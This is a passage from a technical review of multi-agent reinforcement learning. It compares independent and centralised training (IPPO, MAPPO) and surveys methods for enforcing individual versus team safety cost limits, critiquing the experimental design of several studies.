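*On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (Akella, 2025) reports a much larger advantage for central training. Three agents with separate policies had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. After 5,000 training episodes, MAPPO's average reward was 1.92 and IPPO's was −23.19.

Akella also tested learned reward shaping, in which each agent trains an additional network that adds a bonus or penalty to its reward. This aimed to let agents learn more informative local rewards without a central critic. The method scored −24.20, which was not significantly different from IPPO's score, and covered slightly fewer landmarks.

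The comparison with MAPPO is hard to trust because the scores do not appear to be on the same scale. Akella defines the task reward as the negative of the agents' distances from the landmarks, minus penalties for collisions. This reward can never be positive, so a score of 1.92 must include something else, most likely the bonuses that Akella added for covering and approaching landmarks.

Akella states that IPPO and MAPPO received identical bonuses, but this does not resolve the problem, because IPPO covered 0.96 of the three landmarks on average and MAPPO only 0.27, so IPPO should have earned more of the coverage bonus. Akella interprets MAPPO's result as a sophisticated strategy that keeps total distances small, but even perfect positioning would only raise the distance term to zero. Akella also does not break the scores down into distances, collisions and bonuses.

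The reported effect sizes also do not match the scores. This kind of effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of results. For MAPPO and IPPO, the effect size calculated from the printed averages and standard deviations is about 27, but Akella reports 2.76. Each method had only three training runs, and MAPPO used a higher learning rate and more passes over each batch than IPPO.

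Papoudakis and colleagues trained both methods for 20 million steps on a version of the same task and found almost no difference between them. Akella's agents trained for at most 125,000 steps. The 25-point gap is therefore weak evidence that navigation requires a central critic. The comparison between IPPO and learned shaping is less doubtful because both used the same learning rates and number of passes, but it covers only one design for the shaping network.

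### Playing with unfamiliar teammates

Agents that train together may learn conventions, such as always passing on the left, that fail with other agents. In earlier work, some agents that won every game with their training partners won none with new ones. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (LeRoy and Kolb, 2025) examines whether independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO) has this weakness.

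LeRoy and Kolb used a task in which two observers spot moving targets and two drones chase them. The drones run out of charge unless they catch targets, and they depend on the observers to see beyond their own range. The agents were trained with IPPO, each with its own reward, policy and critic. For comparison, LeRoy and Kolb also trained agents with rotating partners. In every episode, they drew each agent's policy at random from a pool of three that learned by different methods. They then replaced one agent at a time with a policy trained by a value-based method that neither group had encountered in training.

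| Training method | Average reward with familiar teammates | Average reward with an unfamiliar teammate |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 125 | 129 |
| Rotating partners | 153 | 175 |
| Shared networks for each role | −4 | 6 |

IPPO scored no worse with the newcomer than without it, which suggests that its agents did not depend on a convention that only they shared. LeRoy and Kolb propose that non-stationarity helped, because an agent cannot rely on one fixed response from teammates that keep changing as they learn. They did not test this explanation, for example by training an agent beside teammates that had stopped learning.

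The further conclusion that IPPO matches training with rotating partners has weaker support. Training with rotating partners earned an average reward 35% higher, but the difference was not statistically significant because rewards varied so much, with standard deviations of 154 and 180. With data this noisy, a real advantage could easily go undetected. Rotation also required three times as many steps in total, since three policies had to learn for each agent.

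The agents with shared networks never learned the task, so their low score is not evidence of overfitting to familiar partners. It does show that sharing can hurt as well as help. In StarCraft, sharing pooled the experience of agents working for one reward, whereas here the agents had individual rewards, and sharing failed even though drones shared only with drones and observers only with observers.

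### Newer benchmarks

In comparisons from 2026, neither independent nor centralised training has consistently done better. In *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator designed for fast experiments, IPPO and MAPPO both performed well in most scenarios, but IPPO beat MAPPO in crossfire, vsrangers and ambush. The study suggests that how much a central critic helps depends on what the agents cannot see and what state information is available in training.

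*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for V2X Resource Allocation* (2026) tests this more systematically on allocating radio resources among vehicles, adding difficulties step by step. Central critics consistently did better when agents had only partial information, although the gain for PPO was small. They had no consistent advantage when agents could see everything.

In the same study, limiting agents to local information reduced performance in the network with 4 agents, but with 16 agents most methods did better on local observations than on the global state. This resembles Yu and colleagues' finding that a critic can have too much input, although in this study the information given to the policies changed as well.

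*A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026) found clearer evidence for centralised training in a simulated board game that mixes cooperation and competition. MAPPO learned faster than independent learners and kept higher returns over the long term.

*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) tests whether popular benchmarks require agents to infer hidden information and coordinate on it. It trains IPPO and MAPPO, each with and without memory, on 37 scenarios that include battles, cooking, Hanabi and robot control. If agents without memory do as well as agents with it, the task probably gives them little to infer from past observations. If IPPO's independent critic and MAPPO's centralised critic performed equally well on such a task, that would be weak evidence about how they compare on harder ones. The study also tunes the settings for every scenario and gives each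 agent its own networks, which avoids two common sources of confusion.

### How the set-ups explain the results

| Study | Reward | Networks | Tuning | IPPO compared with MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | Team | Shared | IPPO adjusted by map, MAPPO scores from another team | Far ahead on two hard maps |
| Yu and colleagues | Team | Shared in all but one task | Both tuned | Close, but behind in some larger teams |
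| Papoudakis and colleagues | Team | Shared in the results above | Each tuned on one task per environment | Behind in crowded warehouses and some battles |
| Sun and colleagues | Team | Shared | Clipping set by team size | Similar |
| Akella | Team distances plus bonuses | Separate policies | Unequal learning rates and passes | Scores not comparable |
| LeRoy and Kolb | Individual | Separate | No MAPPO runs | Not tested |

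Unequal tuning and the early critic's limited input explain most of IPPO's lead in 2020. Partial information explains many of the cases in which MAPPO leads, especially when several agents can interfere with one another. Shared networks helped in StarCraft but failed with the drones and observers, perhaps because the rewards and the mix of roles differed.

The studies still disagree on the StarCraft map 3s5z, where Yu and colleagues measured a 97% win rate for both IPPO and MAPPO, while Papoudakis and colleagues measured a return of 13.4 for IPPO and 20.4 for MAPPO. Both studies used team rewards and shared networks. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned their StarCraft settings on this map and trained for 40 million steps, four times the maximum in Yu and colleagues' main StarCraft runs, so neither poor tuning for the map nor short training is a likely cause. The remaining possible causes are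 details of the code, such as how the critic scales its targets, which Yu and colleagues found could change MAPPO's final performance considerably.

The table has no row in which agents learn from individual rewards under both methods. IPPO's ties with MAPPO all come from tasks where every agent received the team's reward, so they are not evidence of whether agents that see only their own reward would perform equally well for the team.

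## Experiments that compare individual and team safety limits

The comparisons of IPPO and MAPPO on reward included no safety costs, so they don't show whether agents that each limit their own cost can keep a team safe. Several studies have since added costs and limits. In the best known, the independent learners went far over the limit, but they were trained without the cost.

### Robots made of several agents

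Gu and colleagues tested MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on two sets of simulated tasks that they built, Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo and Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite. MuJoCo is a physics simulator for moving bodies, and Robosuite is a collection of robot-arm tasks. Each agent controls part of a robot. In Ant 2x4, two agents each control four joints of one four-legged robot. In HalfCheetah 6x1, six agents each control one joint of a running robot. All the agents in a task share its reward.

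Every unsafe step adds a cost of 1. The Ant robots must stay upright and keep away from the walls of a corridor, and HalfCheetah must stay 9 metres from moving bombs. In the arm task, the agents must fit a peg into a hole without letting the peg enter a forbidden area. The limits on total cost range from 0.2 for Ant to 30 for the arms.

Gu and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian started from unsafe policies and soon reduced their costs to zero or nearly zero, while IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO far exceeded the limits. No method earned more reward than HAPPO on any task. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more than MACPO, and on the difficult Ant tasks it also earned more than MAPPO, which was trained without a cost limit.

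These results provide little evidence about independent learning, because the lack of a cost term in the objectives of IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO is enough to explain why all three broke the limits. Without that term, training encouraged agents to avoid the walls only when doing so also raised the reward. MAPPO and HAPPO broke the limits even though they use central information in training.

Comparing HAPPO with MAPPO-Lagrangian is more informative. Both update agents one at a time with PPO's clipping, and Gu and colleagues gave them the same learning rate, clipping range and number of passes over the data. The main difference is the cost term, so the comparison shows roughly the effect of a cost signal, which removes nearly all the violations but reduces reward somewhat. Gu and colleagues did not run the corresponding comparison for independent learners, IPPO with and without a cost term.

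The tasks also cannot distinguish individual limits from a team limit. Costs depend on the position of the whole machine, so all its agents incur the same cost at the same moment, and an agent that keeps its own cost under the limit keeps every agent's cost under it. For the same reason, the tasks do not expose the flaw in MACPO's safety proof.

Later results for the two methods are less clear-cut. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) compares them on two Ant tasks and a HalfCheetah task under tight limits. After a million steps, MACPO met the limit on all three tasks and MAPPO-Lagrangian on two, but only at very low reward. The limits are easier to meet at that stage because a robot that has barely learned to walk seldom gets near a wall. After ten million steps, MAPPO-Lagrangian met all three limits, with rewards of 1,549 and 1,723 on the Ant tasks, while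 MACPO met only the HalfCheetah limit.

Newer benchmarks have kept much of the original design. Ji and colleagues also made multi-agent robots by dividing single robots into body segments, and one of their costs is the speed of the whole robot. *Co2PO* (2026) takes four multi-agent baselines from Ji and colleagues' algorithm library (MAPPO, HAPPO, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian), and again none of them is an independent learner with a cost term.

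### Individual and team limits side by side

Aydeniz and colleagues directly compared individual and team safety limits in six domains: a rover exploration task, three small navigation and pursuit games, and two of the MuJoCo robots. In most of these domains, the agents are separate bodies.

In the exploration task, up to ten rovers search for points of interest. A point counts only if enough rovers observe it at the same time, and the number required is called the coupling. The team receives its reward only at the end of the episode. Each of the three games has three cooperating agents and an adversary that also learns. In physical deception, the cooperating agents try to reach a landmark before the adversary. In keep away, the adversary pushes them off their target. In predator prey, the cooperating agents chase a faster adversary around obstacles. Collisions carry a cost in all four tasks.

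All versions of the method built on MAPPO and used a team reward, a central reward critic and shared network weights. Agents with individual limits each had their own multiplier, a local cost estimator and an equal share of the team's limit. Agents with a team limit shared one multiplier and one cost estimator that took the whole team's observations and actions as input.

| Domain | Result of individual and team limits |
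|---|---|
| Rover exploration | Both cut cost to about half that of MAPPO without a cost term. The team limit gave more reward as the number of rovers grew |
| Physical deception | Similar final performance. The team limit reached it in fewer steps |
| Keep away | No significant difference |
| Predator prey | No significant difference |
| Ant and HalfCheetah | Only the team limit tested |

Aydeniz and colleagues report no domain in which individual limits did better than team limits. They conclude that team limits help in tasks with more cooperation and less uncertainty, and make no difference when uncertainty is high. The games fit this pattern only loosely, because all three have a learning adversary, yet the team limit still sped up learning in physical deception.

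The team version's advantage with many rovers has at least three possible causes. Its cost estimator had more information. The team limit also let one rover collide more often if others collided less, which a fixed split does not allow. Finally, the individual limits may have been stricter, if each collision counted in full against both rovers.

The paper's definitions are not enough to show how strict each limit was. They set the team's cost at 0 or 1 per step, so with the discount factor of 0.9 that Aydeniz and colleagues used, the discounted total can never exceed 10. Yet the team limits in the main rover tests ranged from 20 to 75. The researchers presumably added up collisions some other way in the experiments, but without knowing how, we cannot tell whether the two versions allowed the same number.

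### What the exploration bonus contributed

Both versions also gave agents a bonus for reaching unfamiliar observations. Aydeniz and colleagues added it because agents under a tight limit can learn to avoid collisions by hardly moving. They measured the effects of the bonus and the type of limit in separate comparisons.

| | Individual limits | Team limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the bonus** | Tested | Not tested |
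| **With the bonus** | Tested | Tested |

The left-hand column shows the effect of the bonus. With six rovers, a coupling of 2 and a limit of 2, agents with the bonus earned much more reward but had slightly higher costs than those without it. At a coupling of 4, where the limit was looser, the bonus again raised reward, and costs were similar. In these tests, the bonus helped agents do the task but did not make them safer.

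The paper's headline result is a reduction in unsafe behaviour of up to 50%. In the rover tests, this halving is relative to MAPPO with neither a cost term nor a bonus. The bonus did not lower costs when tested by itself, so the reduction probably comes from adding a safety limit, whether individual or team.

The bottom row compares the types of limit, but only among agents that receive the bonus. The effect of a team limit might differ without the bonus. On Ant and HalfCheetah, agents with a team limit and the bonus earned more reward at lower cost than agents with individual limits and no bonus. Aydeniz and colleagues attribute this to the bonus, because they treat the two kinds of limit as equivalent in these tasks.

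Another exploration method made results worse. Gu and colleagues' version of MAPPO-Lagrangian rewards policies for being random, a common way to keep agents exploring. It performed worst of all under the tight rover limit. Its agents kept exceeding the limit, so their multipliers kept growing. Comparisons with this baseline therefore reflect its random actions as well as its individual limits.

### IPPO with a Lagrange multiplier

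Unlike these experiments, *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used IPPO with a cost signal, in one of five simulated power-system tasks. The task has twelve devices at fixed points on a local electricity network: four batteries, four solar inverters and four flexible loads, which can reduce or postpone their demand. Every half hour for a day, each device chooses its own settings. The devices share one reward, which is higher when the network loses less power.

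The first of three costs counts the buses (the network's connection points) whose voltage is outside a safe band of 0.94 to 1.06 times the nominal value. The second counts overloaded lines. The third covers problems at the devices, such as a battery command that exceeds what the battery can store. Each device receives the voltage at its own bus and four nearby ones, along with the lowest, highest and average voltage on the whole network.

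In the constrained version, IPPO-Lagrangian, agents choose actions independently but train on a team reward, team-wide costs and a shared multiplier. Each cost has its own critic, and the voltage and line costs are counts for the entire network. Devices of the same type also share a policy and critic.

Training for plain IPPO also took safety into account, through a fixed penalty for voltage violations. Pan and colleagues ran another version with that penalty doubled. The experiment therefore compares fixed penalties with one that adjusts during training.

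| Method | Power loss (MW) | Violation steps, normal conditions | Violation steps, narrower band | Violation steps, higher demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO, fixed penalty | 0.1974 | 0 | 4.91 | 0.23 |
| IPPO, doubled penalty | 0.1974 | 0 | 4.91 | 0.23 |
| Fixed local voltage rule | 0.2031 | 0 | 5.97 | 0.33 |
| IPPO-Lagrangian | 0.2051 | 0.0067 | 7.94 | 0.83 |
| No control | 0.2052 | 0 | 8.73 | 0.93 |

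The figures are averages over five seeds, and violations are counted out of 48 steps per day. With the narrower band of 0.96 to 1.04, IPPO-Lagrangian broke the voltage limit in 16.5% of steps, compared with 10.2% for plain IPPO and 18.2% when the devices did nothing. A simple rule that responds to the voltage at each device's own bus also did better than IPPO-Lagrangian, at 12.4%.

Under normal conditions, voltages stay within the band even if every device is idle, so the multiplier had almost no violations to react to. The narrower band applied only in testing, and the violation rates under it show how much spare room each policy happened to leave. Because they don't measure how well the agents learned to meet a limit they trained on, they don't establish that independent learners cannot hold a shared limit.

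Pan and colleagues' single-controller tasks support the same conclusion. In one, a single PPO agent manages six flexible loads on a smaller network. On average, 0.0003 buses per step were outside the band with plain PPO, 0.017 with a Lagrange multiplier and 0.207 with no control. Pan and colleagues explain that once violations become rare, the multiplier's signal is too sparse, and the agent settles on a cautious policy. No other agents were learning in that task, so non-stationarity cannot explain why PPO did worse with the multiplier.

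Multipliers greatly reduced violations where they were common. In a task where one agent schedules 54 generators, plain PPO overloaded lines in 36% of steps and ran short of reserve capacity in 7%. With multipliers, the overload rate fell to 6% and the shortages disappeared, but operating costs rose from £1.58 million to £3.50 million a day.

The twelve-device task has no MAPPO-Lagrangian or central controller to compare with, so its results cannot show how much is lost by learning independently. The benchmark also includes a task with individual rewards, a market in which five generating companies each maximise their own profit. Overloaded lines are a joint cost in this market, but Pan and colleagues record them only as a diagnostic, and no company trains on them.

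*A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (2025) compares IPPO and MAPPO, both with a fixed penalty on cost, with a proposed variant of MAPPO that uses a learned multiplier. The variant differs from IPPO in both its critic and how it penalizes cost, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of either change.

### An experiment that would isolate the cost signal

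A controlled test would train the same agents on the same task and change only whose costs each agent receives. The difficulty is keeping everything else equal, including how strict the limits are.

Suppose that four robots share a warehouse and the team may have at most 8 collisions per episode on average. In one version, each robot has a limit of 2 and is charged 0.5 for every collision it is in, so that a collision between two robots counts only once in the team's total. If all four robots meet their limits, the team has at most 8 collisions. In the other version, each robot is charged a quarter of the team's collisions, again with a limit of 2. This also allows at most 8 collisions, so the limits in the two versions are on the same scale.

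With two robots, the versions would be identical, since each robot would incur a cost of 0.5 per collision either way. The test needs at least three robots and situations in which one of them causes harm to others. For example, a robot might stop in a narrow aisle and make two robots behind it collide. The collision would appear in the team's record but not in that robot's own. Theory predicts that individual cost signals will do worst in such cases, because the robot that could prevent the collision incurs no cost when it happens.

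Two more versions would separate the effects that earlier experiments mixed together.

| Cost signal | Input to the cost critic | What the comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| None | No cost critic | |
| Own collisions | Own observation | Effect of having any cost signal |
| Team's collisions | Own observation | Effect of whose costs the agent sees |
| Team's collisions | All observations | Effect of a central cost critic |

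Every robot would keep its own policy, reward critic and, where there is a cost, multiplier. Under the team signal, the multipliers would stay equal if they started equal and used the same step size and data. Running all four versions once with local rewards and once with a team reward would cover the case that the experiments on reward left out. Each version would need the same tuning budget, because the best step size for the multiplier may differ between versions.

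The limit has to affect training, unlike the voltage limit in PowerZooJax. One way to ensure this is to train the robots without a cost first, then set the limit at half the number of collisions they had. The individual costs must also account for all the harm. If each device's cost in PowerZooJax covered only the voltage at its own bus, the costs would leave out 129 of the 141 buses.

The final comparison should score every version on the team's total collisions. *Co2PO* uses several measures that would suit this test, including the share of episodes over the limit, the highest average cost at any checkpoint in training, and the best reward among checkpoints that met the limit, which would reveal robots that stay safe by standing still.

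Swapping a single component in this way is practical. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) replaced seven agents' local multipliers, which the agents had kept consistent by exchanging messages, with one global multiplier. Operating cost differed by about 0.09% over ten seeds. But both versions targeted the same team-wide average, so neither had agents that observed only their own costs.

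Aydeniz and colleagues came closest to the full test, but they changed the cost signal, the critic's input and the number of multipliers at the same time, and all their agents had a team reward. None of these studies changed the cost signal alone, though others may have.

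## Experiments with ways to tell each agent about team safety

When a robot blocks a narrow aisle and others collide behind it, individual costs don't penalize it for staying there. A team cost does, but it also penalizes robots in distant aisles. Researchers have tried several ways to give agents more useful information about team safety. Some are used only during training, while others require agents to communicate for as long as they operate.

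### Dividing the blame

*SafeDiSTL* measures how badly the team as a whole breaks a safety rule and divides the result among the agents according to how strongly each agent's actions affected it. The cost at each step is the increase in the worst violation so far. If a package that several robots are pushing overlaps an obstacle by 1 cm, then 3 cm, then 2 cm, the costs are 1, 2 and 0, which add up to the worst overlap, 3 cm.

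A differentiable simulator then calculates how much a small change in each agent's action would change the safety score of the whole episode, including delayed effects. Let $z_{i,t}$ be the size of that effect for agent $i$ at step $t$, and $\Delta c_t$ the team's new cost. With $n$ agents, agent $i$ pays

$$\tilde c_{i,t} = n\,\Delta c_t\,\frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_j z_{j,t}}.$$

If the new cost is 2 and the effects of three agents are 6, 3 and 1, the agents receive costs of 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6, which still average 2. All the agents share one Lagrange multiplier, which depends on the undivided team cost.

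This formula does not account for the direction of an agent's influence, so an agent pushing the package away from the obstacle can receive as much blame as one pushing towards it.

The tests included a transport task, in which three agents push a package past obstacles to a goal, and a navigation task, in which four agents pass through two barriers while staying in radio contact. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agents reached the goal without breaking the safety rule, averaged over six training runs.

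| Task | MAPPO, reward only | MAPPO-Lagrangian | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, one obstacle | 8.8 | 7.0 | 35.6 |
| Transport, two obstacles | 2.5 | 4.5 | 16.2 |
| Transport, three obstacles | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Connected navigation | 0.8 | 32.8 | 43.9 |

These gains do not always come from fewer violations. In navigation, SafeDiSTL kept the agents in contact in 54.7% of episodes and MAPPO-Lagrangian in 56.6%, but SafeDiSTL's agents reached the goal in 71.9% of episodes and MAPPO-Lagrangian's in 53.0%.

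The two methods also differed in ways besides how they divided the cost. SafeDiSTL's agents shared a policy network, while MAPPO-Lagrangian's agents had separate networks and incurred a cost at every step of a violation. It is fairer to compare SafeDiSTL with versions of itself that split the cost equally. The best of these achieved safe success in 5.6% of episodes with one obstacle and 12.0% in navigation, so dividing the cost by influence probably helped in those tasks.

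SafeDiSTL's way of dividing the cost among agents did not help in a traffic task, where six agents control how many vehicles enter a shared central region. SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as reward-only MAPPO, compared with 43% for MAPPO-Lagrangian, and both nearly eliminated overcrowding. But splitting the same worst-violation cost equally led to 79% as many trips, with similarly little overcrowding. Perhaps equal blame is roughly fair when every agent sends vehicles to the same place.

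SafeDiSTL needs a simulator that can calculate these effects, or many extra simulations to estimate them. Once trained, the agents choose actions separately, but they still need some information about one another. Their observations include teammates' positions in the transport task and radio messages in the navigation task.

### Agreeing on a price

When agents share a resource such as electricity, it is easy to tell which of them are responsible for overuse, but they still need to agree on how heavily to penalize use. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, they do this by exchanging Lagrange multipliers, which set the penalty for each unit used.

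Each agent first trains alone on a wide range of prices, with the price as an input to its policy. In use, each agent $i$ keeps its own copy of the price, $\lambda^i$, and updates it in two steps:

$$\lambda^i \leftarrow \max\!\big(0,\ \lambda^i + \alpha\,(u^i - c/n)\big), \qquad \lambda^i \leftarrow \lambda^i + \epsilon\,(\bar\lambda^i - \lambda^i).$$

Here $u^i$ is the agent's current consumption, $c$ is the team's limit, $\bar\lambda^i$ is the average of the agent's neighbours' prices, and $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ are step sizes. The agent raises its price when it uses more than an equal share of the limit, then moves its price towards its neighbours' prices. If two agents with a joint limit of 10 use 7 and 3, the first raises its price and the second lowers its own by the same amount. Averaging cancels the two changes, which is correct because the team is exactly at its limit.

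In the main test, two of the seven buildings had twice the demand of the others. Each building could buy electricity, use a battery or postpone demand, and average purchases had to stay below 27% of peak demand. When the buildings exchanged prices, their multipliers converged and the backlog of postponed demand stayed stable. Without the exchange, they met the limit only by postponing more and more demand, and the prices of the two high-demand buildings rose to the maximum of 15.

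The study concludes that communication is necessary for a workable solution. However, without the averaging step, the update holds every building to the same individual limit, $c/n$, even though their demand differs. Limits proportional to demand might have worked without communication, but the study did not test them.

Penalty weights are hard to set in advance. The researchers also trained 414 IPPO policies, each with a different pair of fixed penalty weights on electricity use and postponed demand. Only 7 of them met the grid limit while keeping the backlog stable.

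The buildings' costs were almost the same as under one global price, although the average prices in the two versions were quite different (1.49 and 2.11). Consumption was about 5% below the limit in both, so the comparison gives little evidence about how they perform when the limit leaves no slack.

The method scales easily. Training one policy for each of the two types of building took 27 minutes in total, and the same policies were used for groups of 7 to 1,000 buildings.

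The paper also proves an upper bound on how far the team can exceed its limit. The bound shrinks with a better-connected network, more rounds of averaging, smaller multiplier updates and more accurate policies. It assumes that the average multiplier converges to the right value, which the fixed step size in the experiments does not guarantee. It also assumes that no agent affects another's state and that rewards and costs are sums of separate contributions. These assumptions eliminate the duality gap that can make multiplier methods fail, but they also rule out collisions.

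### Choosing actions in pairs

The cost of collisions can be written as a sum of costs for pairs of robots. A coordination graph links agents whose actions jointly affect a reward or cost. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, link every pair of agents and train two value functions that all the pairs share. One, $Q_r$, estimates a pair's future reward, and the other, $Q_c$, its future collisions. The agents then look for the joint action that maximises

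$$\sum_{\{i,k\}} \Big[\,Q_r(o^{ik}, a^i, a^k) - \lambda\, Q_c(o^{ik}, a^i, a^k)\Big],$$

where $o^{ik}$ is what the pair observes. A designer can change $\lambda$ after training, so one trained model offers a range of trade-offs between reward and safety.

Ten agents with 25 actions each have about $10^{14}$ joint actions, far too many to check one by one, so the agents use a procedure called Max-Sum. For each of its possible actions, an agent receives a message from every pair it belongs to. The message gives the best value the pair could reach if the partner responds well, taking into account the partner's commitments to other agents. After several rounds of messages, each agent picks the action with the highest total value. This takes about 280,000 calculations per step for ten agents.

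The robots at the junction would still need a shared way to choose between two equally good joint actions. During training, the method adds the same random noise to the values that all the agents use, so they would all break such ties the same way.

The accompanying theorem bounds the error in the learned values:

$$\lVert \hat Q - Q^* \rVert_\infty \;\le\; \frac{\beta + \epsilon_{\text{MS}}}{1-\gamma} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right).$$

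Here $\beta$ is the error from learning each pair's values separately, $\epsilon_{\text{MS}}$ is the error from imperfect message passing, and $m$ is the number of samples. Neural networks add a further error. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound multiplies $\beta$ and $\epsilon_{\text{MS}}$ by 100.

The theorem bounds errors in value estimates, not the number of collisions. A separate convergence result covers the constraint, but it requires a policy that stays strictly below the collision limit. The experiments set that limit to zero, so no policy can stay below it. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantees do not strictly cover the policy that the agents run. The collision estimates assume that agents will pursue only reward from the next step onwards, but the agents will keep trying to avoid collisions.

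In the test task, agents spread out to cover landmarks, with two training runs per setting. With three agents, the method covered up to 47.6% of the landmarks, with 0.0055 collisions per step. The detailed results do not support the 70–82% coverage mentioned in the main text. MAPPO-Lagrangian covered at most 10.5% and had at least 0.0067 collisions per step. Reward-only MAPPO also covered only about 10%, so poor training of the comparison methods may explain part of the gap.

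The advantage was less clear with ten agents. MAPPO-Lagrangian covered 12.6% of landmarks with 0.025 collisions per step, while the coordination graph, at its closest setting, covered 12.2% with 0.034 collisions per step. MAPPO-Lagrangian's coverage varied too much between runs to show that it was better, but these figures contradict the paper's claim that its method dominates every alternative at all team sizes.

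### Listening only to neighbours

In large teams, agents may be able to use information only from those nearby. Scal-MAPPO-L, a method from 2024, estimates each agent's advantages from a limited neighbourhood. Unlike the price-exchange method, it allows agents to affect one another's states. According to *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, the number of state-action combinations Scal-MAPPO-L must handle grows exponentially with neighbourhood size, and its experiments used at most 12 agents.

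*Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* introduces SS-MARL, in which agents within a fixed distance of each other exchange messages. A neural network weighs the messages by importance and combines them into a summary of fixed length. Repeating the exchange brings in information from further away. Because the summary's length doesn't depend on the number of neighbours, a policy trained in a small team can run in a larger one.

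During training, the reward and cost critics use information from the whole team. Agents update one at a time under individual cost limits, as in MACPO. When an update would break several limits, a recovery step gives the most weight to the limits that the update would exceed by the most. The paper's safety proof relies on MACPO's flawed cost lemma, so the evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

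In the main test, each agent had to reach its own goal without colliding with anything, and its limit was one collision per episode. An episode succeeded only if every agent reached its goal. The test compared SS-MARL with InforMARL, whose agents have the same local information but learn from a collision penalty in the reward, and with MACPO, whose agents see everything. The table shows results for the versions with shared policies.

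| Agents | SS-MARL: success, collisions | InforMARL: success, collisions | MACPO: success, collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100%, 2.1 | 98%, 3.9 | 87%, 7.7 |
| 6 | 93%, 4.1 | 52%, 11.7 | 0%, 23.5 |
| 9 | 3%, 7.0 | 0%, 14.0 | 0%, 38.2 |

The collision figures appear to be team totals. If so, SS-MARL stayed within its limit at every team size, although teams of nine almost never finished the task. SS-MARL and InforMARL had the same information, so SS-MARL's lead suggests that separating cost from reward helped, but their training procedures also differed in other ways.

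Policies trained with three agents succeeded in more than 90% of episodes when used with 96 agents, without further training. These episodes lasted 200 steps, twice as long as in the earlier test with nine agents, so the 3% success rate in that test may partly reflect a lack of time. It is unclear whether the safety limit still held in the larger teams, because the paper reports only that collisions stayed below five per agent.

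### Sending warnings

Agents may not need to communicate all the time. In *Co2PO*, each agent predicts whether it will incur a significant cost within the next eight steps. If the predicted risk is high enough, it posts a message to a shared blackboard, containing a summary of its state, its intentions, its estimated risk and a signal about yielding. Other agents read up to three messages from the agents in the most similar states. The threshold for posting adjusts so that agents write about 5% of the time.

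In the blocked aisle, the robots about to collide could post warnings for the blocking robot to read. The blocking robot would still need an incentive to respond, such as a team cost in training. Co2PO provides that incentive by combining such warnings with a Lagrange multiplier on team cost.

The tests used a cost limit of 25 and three training runs per method. On four tasks with a speed limit, Co2PO's best policies within the cost limit earned an average reward of 1,709, against 1,593 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. But Co2PO was less safe, with an average cost of 12.3 at the end of training, against 1.5 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. During training, Co2PO's cost peaked at five to six times the limit, and 29% to 45% of its evaluation episodes broke the limit, while none of MAPPO-Lagrangian's did.

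The multiplier settings may explain much of this difference in safety. MAPPO-Lagrangian started with a multiplier of 0.78 and a step size 50 times smaller than Co2PO's, so its multiplier could fall only slowly. Co2PO started at 0.1, which left its agents freer to explore at first.

The warnings seem to have raised reward. Without the blackboard, Co2PO's reward fell from 2,054 to 1,907 on one task and from 1,468 to 1,365 on another, which was about the same as MAPPO-Lagrangian's reward on each. Posting at every step also gave lower rewards than posting only when risk was high. When the agents had no direct training in predicting risk, reward on the second task fell to 566 and the cost rose above the limit.

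These tasks divide one robot's body among several agents, so the results give little evidence about warnings between separate robots. Three further tasks required agents to reach goals in a shared space. No method incurred any cost in the easiest of these, and every method exceeded the limit in every evaluation episode of the other two.

### Ruling out unsafe actions

The methods so far limit average cost, while others aim for no violations at all. Setting the limit to zero would achieve this in principle, but *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works badly with Lagrange multipliers. Cost cannot be negative, so it never falls below the limit, and the multiplier rises after every violation without ever coming down. Policy updates then become larger, which makes training unstable.

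One advantage of a zero limit is that the team has no allowance to divide among its agents. If no agent ever enters an unsafe state, the whole team is safe. Each agent can monitor its own surroundings, though its safety may still depend on what the others do.

Shields, which replace dangerous actions before they take effect, are the most direct way to prevent violations. Designers often build them before training so that they protect the agents during both training and use. Zhang and colleagues note that shields for several agents are hard to design and that automatic methods for building them scale poorly. Shields can also cause deadlocks. At the junction, a shield that stops any robot when another is nearby would prevent collisions, but both robots might wait forever.

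Another approach is to learn which states are safe. A control barrier function $B$ is zero or negative in a set of safe states and limits how quickly the agents may approach the edge of that set:

$$B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t) + \alpha\big(B(x_t)\big) \le 0.$$

With $\alpha(B) = B/2$, for example, the next value can be at most half the current one. Starting from −4, $B$ can rise to −2, then −1, then −0.5, but never above zero.

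Distance to the nearest robot does not always make a good barrier function, because it ignores speed. In *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025), the same group uses the worst violation that lies ahead under a given policy:

$$V(x) = \max_{k \ge 0} h(x_k), \qquad x_0 = x,$$

where $h$ is positive in unsafe states. As long as the agents keep following that policy, the worst violation still to come cannot increase, so $V$ meets the barrier condition wherever it is zero or negative. Agents can learn $V$ from experience without a model of how the environment works.

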